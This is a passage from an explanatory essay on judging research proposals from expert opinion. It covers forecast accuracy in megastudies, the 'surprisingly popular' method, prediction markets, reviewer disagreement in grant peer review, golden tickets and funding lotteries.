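If a quarter of the variance in the measured results reflects real differences between programmes, even perfect forecasts would have a correlation of only about 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with those results. Forecasts with a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects would have a correlation of about 0.2 with the measured results, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 53 programmes.

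The best performers may also owe some of their success to luck. Even if all 53 programmes had the same effect, the highest measured effect would be about 2.3 standard errors above the average. In *A guide to megastudies* (2022), Duckworth and Milkman recommend adjusting the winner's result downwards for this reason. A funder who finds that a low-rated intervention won should test it again before concluding that the experts had overlooked it. For example, the best message in a megastudy of flu messages at Walmart's pharmacies told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you", and two further studies confirmed the value of similar wording.

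### How often low-rated interventions should prove strong

Unless experts rank interventions perfectly, some of those they rate low will be among the best. The table shows how often this happens if forecasts and true effects both follow bell curves. The middle column gives the share of the best tenth of interventions that experts ranked in the bottom half. The last column gives the chance that an intervention they ranked in the bottom half is in the best tenth.

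| Correlation between forecasts and true effects | Share of the best tenth that experts placed in the bottom half | Chance that a bottom-half intervention is in the best tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 0.3% |

If the correlation between expert forecasts and actual results is 0.5, about one in six of the best interventions comes from the half that experts rated lower. A foundation would have to test about 31 interventions from that half to find one of the best, compared with about six from the top half. Testing low-rated proposals at random therefore makes sense only if the tests are very cheap or the forecasts are poor.

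Strong support from a minority might help identify the better interventions among those with low average forecasts. Neither the accuracy of the average forecast nor the failure to pick the gym study's winners shows whether it does. A researcher could test this with the platform's forecasts by comparing low-average interventions for which a few people predicted a large effect with those for which nobody did. If the first group turned out to have larger effects, funders would have a reason to look again at divisive proposals. The researcher would also need to check whether the optimists predict large effects for everything, because their support would then carry little information.

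Another obstacle is that organisers rarely test the proposals they rate lowest. For the Walmart study, scientists submitted more than 30 designs and the leaders chose nine, partly by forecasting each one's impact. Duckworth and Milkman mention a lottery as another way to choose. A lottery would leave out some promising designs, but it would show how often the organisers' low forecasts were wrong.

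Megastudies also tend to test interventions that researchers can assign at random to individuals, such as messages and small payments, and those conducted by 2022 mostly measured behaviour over a month or two. Duckworth and Milkman note that laws and policies are harder to test in megastudies. Experts might be better or worse at judging laws and policies, and their record on gym rewards is weak evidence either way.

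### Whether confidence or disagreement predicts errors

DellaVigna and Pope found that measures of confidence helped predict a forecaster's accuracy. In the platform's data, however, DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters were less accurate. Giving them more weight would probably have made the combined forecasts worse.

It doesn't follow that confidence is useless for comparing proposals. In this invented example, two forecasters each judge two interventions:

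| Forecaster | Intervention | Confidence (1 to 10) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | X | 9 | 5 |
| Anna | Y | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | X | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | Y | 3 | 4 |

Anna is more confident than Ben and less accurate. But both are more confident about X than Y, and both make smaller errors on X. The foundation should ignore the difference in confidence between Anna and Ben and use the difference between X and Y. It can do this by subtracting each person's average confidence from their confidence about X and Y, as in the Chicago data. Researchers could use the same collection to check whether real forecasters resemble Anna and Ben in this respect.

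To test whether disagreement predicts error, researchers should compare it with the error of the panel's mean rather than with individual experts' errors. The experts' average squared error includes their disagreement, so individual errors will tend to be larger where experts disagree more, even if disagreement has no connection with the accuracy of the mean. Researchers should also check whether disagreement adds anything to simpler predictors, since past price swings were a better predictor than disagreement among Ramdowar's AI advisers.

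### The "surprisingly popular" method

If a minority sometimes knows better, a funder needs a way to recognise that minority before the result is known. Drazen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method in 2017. The organiser asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer, then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

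Suppose 40% of experts think that a proposal would work, but the panel predicted, on average, that 25% would think so. Support is 15 percentage points higher than predicted, so the method selects the answer that the proposal would work, although a majority vote would reject it.

For example, a survey might ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg can guess that many others will say yes, because Philadelphia is larger and more famous. People who wrongly say yes have less reason to expect anyone to say no. "No" therefore tends to get more votes than people predict, even when most people answer yes.

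A simple model gives the same result for the proposal. Suppose experts start with odds of 3 to 4 that it would work. If it would work, 40% of them find favourable evidence, and if it would not, only 10% do. Favourable evidence is therefore four times as likely if the proposal would work, so experts who find it raise their odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, and vote yes. Experts who find none lower their odds to 1 to 2, or 33%, and vote no.

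Each expert then predicts the share of yes votes. Someone who gives the proposal a probability p of working expects

40p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 30p per cent.

The prediction is therefore 32.5% for those who vote yes and 20% for those who vote no.

| Truth | Actual yes votes | Average prediction | Answer the method chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal would work | 40% | 25% | yes |
| The proposal would not work | 10% | 21% | no |

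No expert is certain whether the proposal would work, so each predicts that between 10% and 40% of the panel will vote yes. In a large panel, the actual share is 40% if the proposal would work, which is above the average prediction, and 10% if it would not, which is below it. A majority votes no in both cases.

In a panel of 20, chance can make the result wrong. With these numbers, the method accepts a proposal if at least five experts vote yes. It rejects about 5% of proposals that would work and accepts about 4% of those that would not. A majority vote would accept only about 13% of the proposals that would work.

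These error rates depend on strong assumptions. The experts must start from the same odds, answer honestly, vote according to their evidence, and know how common favourable evidence would be if the proposal worked and if it didn't. For a new proposal, few experts could say how many colleagues would find favourable evidence if it worked.

Experts may also misjudge their colleagues' views for reasons unrelated to the evidence. If the proposal is unfashionable and its supporters keep quiet at conferences, experts may predict 25% support when an anonymous survey finds 40%. The method would then choose the proposal even if its supporters had no special knowledge. Similarly, the method can reject a proposal with a few very vocal advocates, because experts may overestimate its support.

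The method is even weaker for priorities that depend on values. Suppose the foundation asks whether preventing deaths now should come before preventing a larger number of deaths late in the century. If 40% say yes and the panel predicted 25%, the organiser learns that people underestimated how many of their colleagues hold that view, but not whether the view is correct. Similarly, a surprisingly popular rating of 5 might come from a minority with better evidence or from one with different values.

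For a factual question, the foundation could use the method to choose which minority opinions to investigate. It could ask each expert, "Will this programme cut deaths from fire by at least 10% within ten years?" and have them predict the share of yes votes. Before relying on the result, it should try the same pair of questions on interventions that researchers are about to test. This check is possible only for interventions whose effects will eventually be known.

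### When each expert holds part of the evidence

A yes-or-no answer, even a correct one, doesn't show why the experts gave it. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, show how much information can be lost when experts report only probabilities. Their example is abstract, but it fits a case like this one.

Suppose deaths from fire fell in a town after a safety programme began, and the cause was either the programme, new building rules or a mild winter. All 20 experts on a panel start by thinking these equally likely. One then studies the building records and rules out the new rules, while another studies the weather and rules out the winter. Combining their findings would show that the programme caused the fall. But each has eliminated only one alternative and so gives the programme a 50% chance. The other 18 experts give it 33%, so the panel's average is 35%.

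The organiser might hope to fix this by publishing the probabilities and asking again. Everyone can now see that two people have each ruled out a third of the possibilities, if they assume that such evidence could only eliminate alternatives to the programme. But the numbers do not show whether the two have ruled out the same alternative. Experts must guess, and the guess determines where the repeated polling ends:

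| What the experts assume about the two pieces of evidence | Final probability for the programme |
|---|---|
| They rule out different alternatives | 100% |
| Every degree of overlap is equally likely | 69% |
| They rule out the same alternative | 50% |

In the first case, only the programme's original third of the probability remains possible, so its chance becomes 100%. In the last case, two thirds remain, so its chance stays at 50%. The middle figure is the average over all the degrees of overlap between those extremes. An organiser who sees the panel agree on 50% could easily conclude that the experts had no more information to give.

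Osipov and Osipov discuss the Bayesian truth serum, an earlier method of Prelec's that rewards honest answers to questions nobody can check. They accept that it works well for many single questions. But honest probabilities alone do not solve this problem, since both informed experts were honest when they said 50%. The surprisingly popular method would also be hard to apply here, because the experts do not know how likely their colleagues are to have studied the records.

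Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a claim proves true, have the same difficulty when traders learn from one another only through prices. Osipov and Osipov cite an experiment by Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer in which traders tried to work out the order in which three genes activate one another. The market failed to combine the traders' evidence in half of the cases when each trader's evidence was private, but the final price closely matched the correct probability every time when all the evidence was public. In an ordinary market, the organiser also can't pay the winners until the answer is known.

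Osipov and Osipov propose a play-money market with a public chat. When trading stops, the organiser decides the payout by a random draw in which the chance of "true" equals the final price. The organiser asks participants to trade as if the claim's truth would decide the payout, and to post any evidence they have. In their example, a contract that pays a dollar starts at 33 cents. The first informed expert buys at that price, then posts building records, which raises the price to 50 cents. The second buys at 50 cents and posts weather records, which raises it to a dollar. Both experts profit by revealing what they know, and the organiser gets their reasons as well as the probability.

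The proposal is so far theoretical. The main proof assumes that experts can verify whatever their colleagues post, that there are enough participants without private evidence to keep the price in line with public information, and that everyone expects the others to follow the organiser's request. The last condition matters because the random draw depends only on the price, so traders who expected a popular claim to do well could profit from buying it whether or not it was true. The example is also unusually clear-cut, since real evidence about an intervention seldom rules out an explanation completely.

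The foundation can get much of the benefit from a Delphi survey by also asking experts in the first round, "What do you know about this proposal that the others may not?" In the town's case, two short notes about the building and weather records would take all 20 experts to 100%.

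## Grant review records of proposals on which reviewers split

Organisers of megastudies rarely test the interventions they rate lowest, and science funders similarly have few results for the proposals their reviewers rate lowest. But funders do have thousands of proposals that were each scored by several experts. A funder typically asks 3 to 12 reviewers to score each application, ranks the applications by average score, and funds them from the top down until the budget runs out.

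### How an average sinks a divided proposal

When a funder accepts only one application in ten, a single critical reviewer can block a proposal that the others support. Suppose the funder scores applications from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst) and funds those with an average of 1.8 or better. If all ten reviewers give a proposal 1.7, it succeeds. If nine give it 1.5 and the tenth gives it 5.0, the average is 1.85 and it fails. A proposal with three perfect scores and seven 3.0s averages 2.4 and also fails. Critics have more influence than supporters because a fundable average is already close to the best possible score. In the example with nine scores of 1.5, the tenth reviewer can improve the average by at most 0.05 but can worsen it by as much as 0.35.

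Linton (2016), in *Improving the Peer review process*, argues that funders should sometimes choose the projects with the most disagreement, even if others have higher average scores. In an article for research managers, Linton gives an example from cancer research. Some researchers believe that tumours make the body grow new blood vessels to feed them, while others believe that tumours form vessel-like channels of their own. A panel balanced between the two schools will give proposals from either side both high and low scores, so the money will go to less controversial work. Linton thinks funders should consider such disagreements worth paying to resolve.

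Linton borrows the Black–Scholes model, which is used in finance to price call options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a price agreed now. If the share rises above that price, the holder buys it and keeps the difference. If it doesn't, she loses only what she paid for the option, so large swings in the share price help her. When the agreed price is close to the current one, the option is worth roughly 0.4 times the standard deviation of the future share price. Linton replaces the share price with a proposal's average score and the volatility with the spread of its scores, which makes divisive proposals more attractive.

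The comparison with a stock option works only if the funder can decide not to continue. Committing to a whole five-year project is like buying the share itself, whereas paying for one year and then deciding whether to continue is something like buying an option. The ability to stop is also why a pilot can make a risky proposal worthwhile.

A bigger problem is that an option's value depends on how widely the outcome could vary, while the spread of scores measures how much reviewers disagree. Proposal B could be worthless or excellent, but its twenty scores are all 3, so Linton's method would assign it no option value. Some of the spread on other proposals may also be scoring noise, which has no option value.

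Franzoni and Stephan (2021) point out in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* that prices in financial markets adjust until riskier investments offer higher returns. Research proposals have no such mechanism, so a risky project may just be a bad one. But they also observe that failed research seldom does damage beyond its cost. This helps Linton's case because it limits the loss when a risky project fails.

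### A test on 227 grants

Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, tested the idea on 2,063 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences from 1999 to 2006, of which 227 won funding. Reviewers scored each application from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst), and the median application had ten reviewers. Barnett and colleagues counted citations up to 2014 for the 805 papers from the funded grants, adjusting for field and year of publication.

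Applications with better average scores later received more citations, and those with the very best scores received about twice the normal number. Neither the standard deviation nor the range of the scores had a detectable effect once the analysis controlled for the average. Citations varied slightly less, if anything, among applications with divided scores. They should have varied more, with more failures and more great successes, if divided scores were a sign of high-risk, high-return work.

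However, the study could test only one kind of split. Disagreement in this sample usually meant that a reviewer disliked an application that most reviewers liked, since the standard deviation of an application's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with its worst score but only 0.05 with its best. An application that one reviewer loved and nine doubted could hardly have been funded, so the study provides almost no evidence about such cases. For applications that most reviewers liked, the result suggests that the average gave the critic's score about the right weight. If two applications have the same average, the one with a harsh critic must also have higher scores from its supporters, and in this sample the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

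The analysis was also poorly suited to finding rare successes. A third of the grants had no citations and one had 104 times the normal number, so Barnett and colleagues added 0.1 to each adjusted count and modelled its logarithm. This stops one famous project from dominating the result, but it reduces the weight of the large successes that Linton's argument depends on. Suppose nine of ten divided projects get no citations and the tenth gets 34 times the normal number, while ten uncontroversial projects each get the normal number. The divided projects have 3.4 times as many citations in total, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives them a score of 0.08, compared with 1 for the uncontroversial projects. The check on how much citations varied used only the middle half of the counts, so it would also miss a one-in-ten success.

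A larger sample would help. If 5% of uncontroversial projects and 10% of those that divided reviewers led to breakthroughs, a study would need about 430 projects of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Barnett and colleagues also had only summary figures for each application, so they couldn't tell a panel split into two camps from one with a single dissenter.

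### How much of a split is noise

A split is useful to a funder only if a new set of reviewers would probably split as well. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, using 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Differences between applications accounted for only 18–29% of the variance in individual reviewers' scores. The rest depended on who reviewed the application and how they happened to judge it. The funders averaged 3.5 to 4.7 reviews per application, but would have needed 8 to 14 for differences between applications to account for 75% of the variance in average scores.

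Correcting every score for the reviewer's usual harshness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Disagreement was about 15% higher among subject experts than among general panel members, perhaps because the experts noticed more problems to argue about or received the most complex applications.

Other studies also find low agreement among reviewers. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Pier and colleagues in which scores varied more across reviewers than across proposals. In *Distributed Peer Review*, Stafford compared two review processes on the same applications and concluded that funding decisions involved a lot of luck.

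Reviewers seem to agree least about the top-scoring applications, where agreement matters most. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance alone would produce some of this gap. If two reviewers each approved a fifth of applications at random, the second would agree with 80% of the first one's rejections but only 20% of the approvals.

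With three reviewers, the spread of scores is a very weak guide to which proposals are divisive. Suppose every proposal in a pool is equally divisive and scores follow a bell curve. By chance alone, the 10% of proposals whose scores vary most will have at least 22 times the variance of the 10% whose scores vary least. With ten reviewers, the figure is about 3.5. A funder that gave extra credit for variance among three scores would mostly be rewarding chance differences between proposals.

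### Whether reviewers penalise novelty

Several studies suggest that reviewers are harder on unusual proposals than on conventional ones, which noise alone would not explain. Franzoni and Stephan cite research by Boudreau and colleagues as evidence that reviewers disfavour novel approaches. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, cite the 2016 version of that research for the related finding that scientists judge proposals in their own field more harshly than those outside it.

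*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* examines more than 100,000 decisions made between 1980 and 2015 on renewing grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It measured risk in four ways, including how far a project departed from the investigator's earlier work and how much it stood out from others in the field. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution published in February 2025, the NIH renewed risky grants at markedly lower rates on every measure. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) describe evidence that since the 2000s the NIH has supported a smaller share of papers based on the newest and oldest ideas than of papers based on ideas of intermediate age, a pattern that did not exist in the 1990s.

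These studies show that reviewers give risky or novel work lower scores, but they can't show that the lower scores are mistaken. If new approaches fail more often, some penalty is reasonable. A penalty for novelty also doesn't have to split reviewers. A whole panel might dislike a new idea and give it similarly low scores, and a rule that favored proposals with widely spread scores would not help it.

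### The missing results of rejected proposals

To find out whether a panel was wrong to reject a proposal, a funder would need to know what the research would have produced, but rejected research usually isn't carried out. Some applicants get money elsewhere, but only if another panel likes the proposal, which they may have rewritten by then. The records therefore contain few results for proposals like C, or for those that one reviewer loved and everyone else dismissed.

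Carson and colleagues say that the NIH has enough grants for a much larger study than Barnett's but has not been willing to give researchers individual reviewers' scores. They think the ideal test would randomly assign applications to different ways of combining scores and follow the results for many years, but they consider it politically infeasible.

Instead, they asked active biomedical researchers how they would use the scores. They showed them abstracts of real projects, each with scores from 30 invented reviewers, and asked them to rank four projects at a time for funding. On the NIH's scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), the researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points worse in exchange for an increase of 1 in the variance. An even split between 3s and 7s has a variance of 4, so it would make up for a difference of 0.4 points. If the same rate applied to extreme cases, an even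 split between 1s and 9s, which averages 5, would rank level with a proposal that everyone scored 3.4, and could still fall below the funding line.

Scientists tolerated disagreement among reviewers more when a project was close to their own field. Adopting these specialists' preferences would have changed about 10% of funding decisions. The experiment shows that the NIH's rule differs from what many of its grant holders would choose, but it doesn't show that projects that divide reviewers turn out better.

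Even for completed projects, citations are a crude measure of value. Barnett and colleagues note that many citations have little worth, and that scientists often say their most cited work is not their best. A project on fire safety could save hundreds of lives but produce one paper that few researchers cite. A clear negative result might save other teams years of work and get no citations. The rewards of risky research can also take a long time to appear, so an early count may miss them.

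### One reviewer's right to choose

Some funders let a single reviewer overrule the average. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes "golden tickets", which allow each reviewer to choose one proposal per funding round for direct support. The Villum Experiment, a Danish programme for untested ideas, has such a rule. According to the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three panel members independently rate each anonymous proposal, and each member may cast one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one. The 2025 panel had 21 members, so at most 21 proposals could receive a decisive vote.

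Golden tickets let a confident minority of reviewers get a proposal funded when the panel disagrees. Because each reviewer has only one ticket, those who give high scores freely gain no advantage. Having reviewers rate proposals independently also protects a lone supporter from pressure. Franzoni and Stephan cite experiments by Lane and colleagues in which reviewers changed their scores in response to colleagues' negative evaluations but not positive ones.

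Golden tickets don't reduce noise and may increase it. Suppose that 25% of the variance in single scores reflects differences between proposals, as in the Norwegian data, and define quality as the average score that an unlimited number of reviewers would give. If one reviewer reads 60 proposals, her favourite will be about 1.2 standard deviations better than the typical proposal. If three reviewers read the same 60, the proposal with the highest average score will be about 1.6 standard deviations better. A golden ticket is therefore worth having only if this definition of quality is wrong because some reviewers see value that averaging would hide, even with an unlimited panel.

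The Villum Foundation also asks reviewers on its review form how confident they are in their assessment, and uses their answers to break ties. This may be a mistake if it favours the more confident reviewer, since confident forecasters on the Social Science Prediction Platform were less accurate than others.

Aarhus University's *New Research Project* announces a study of the programme that will cover how grant holders carried out their research and its results. One published analysis, *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025), examines differences in men's and women's success rates, which is a separate question. The most useful comparison would be between projects funded only because of a decisive vote and projects whose average scores put them just above the funding line.

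### Lotteries among middling proposals

Other funders respond to noise by using lotteries. Mesa reports in *Q&A* that Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation planned to choose some of its grants over three years by combining committee selection with a lottery.

The case for a lottery is strongest if scores near the funding line predict very little. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes two analyses of about 130,000 NIH grants. In the first, grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations. In the second, almost all of this predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. Given a more successful and a less successful grant from the best-scoring fifth, the scores would rank them correctly only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The NIH's funding line usually falls between the top 10% and the top 20%, so a lottery there would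 lose little information.

An ordinary lottery gives A, B, C and D the same chance if they have the same average, so it does not address disagreement or uncertainty. Barnett and colleagues describe a version that Brezis proposed in 2007. The funder first supports every application that reviewers agree is excellent, then holds a lottery among those on which reviewers disagreed but at least some gave a high score. The entry rule gives minority support some weight, and the draw avoids relying on small differences between noisy averages.

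A lottery could also supply some of the missing results, as in a megastudy. The funder would have to include proposals from well below its usual funding cutoff, some with a few strong supporters among the reviewers and some without. Several funders would probably have to pool their results to get enough of each kind.

### Separate questions about value and risk

Reviewers may also split because they treat risk differently. *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance* (2022) reports that in mock evaluations, a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores better than its strengths did, and that differences in how reviewers judged those risks may explain some of the variation in scores. NIH reviewers score five criteria and then give an overall score, weighing the criteria as they see fit. The form has no place to estimate the project's chance of success, so a reviewer can mark down a valuable idea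 because it seems unlikely to work, and nobody can tell by how much.

Franzoni and Stephan propose asking each reviewer for the value of a successful outcome, from 0 to 100, and the probability of achieving it. The organiser multiplies the two to get the expected value, and can also calculate the standard deviation of the outcome from the same answers.

| Invented project | Value if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected value | Standard deviation |
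|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 90% | 9 | 3 |
| Ambitious | 90 | 10% | 9 | 27 |

The form addresses uncertainty, because each reviewer states how likely failure is. It also helps explain disagreement, because it shows whether reviewers differ about the chance of success or about its value. A feasibility study might settle a disagreement about the chance of success. The form is unlikely to reduce noise, since reviewers may be just as inconsistent when they estimate probabilities.

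Reviewers can also give a value and a probability for a secondary outcome, such as a new instrument that turns out to have other uses. Here the published formula needs a correction. For outcomes with values u₁ and u₂ and probabilities P₁ and P₂, Franzoni and Stephan calculate

u₁P₁ + u₂P₂ + (u₁ + u₂)P₁P₂.

The first two terms already include the cases in which both outcomes occur, so adding the third counts those cases twice. If the outcomes are worth 80 and 20 and both are certain, the formula gives 200 instead of 100. An organiser should drop the third term, because it could put a project with two uncertain outcomes above a better project with only one.

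Franzoni and Stephan call the advantages of their form untested hypotheses. They also recognise that the form doesn't show whether a probability is well founded or a guess, so they suggest that reviewers flag proposals about which nobody knows enough to give a meaningful probability. If such a proposal would be very valuable, the funder can pay for a first stage and release the rest of the money when the project reaches a milestone. The funder then has the right to stop after the first stage, which Linton's comparison with options requires.

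IceCube, a neutrino detector built into the ice at the South Pole, began with a small grant of this kind to find out whether drilling was feasible. The original proposal assumed that the ice would be free of bubbles at a depth of about 500 metres, but the actual depth was about 1,500 metres. The completed detector nevertheless traced a neutrino to a source far outside the solar system, which was then only the second known source of neutrinos from space apart from the sun.
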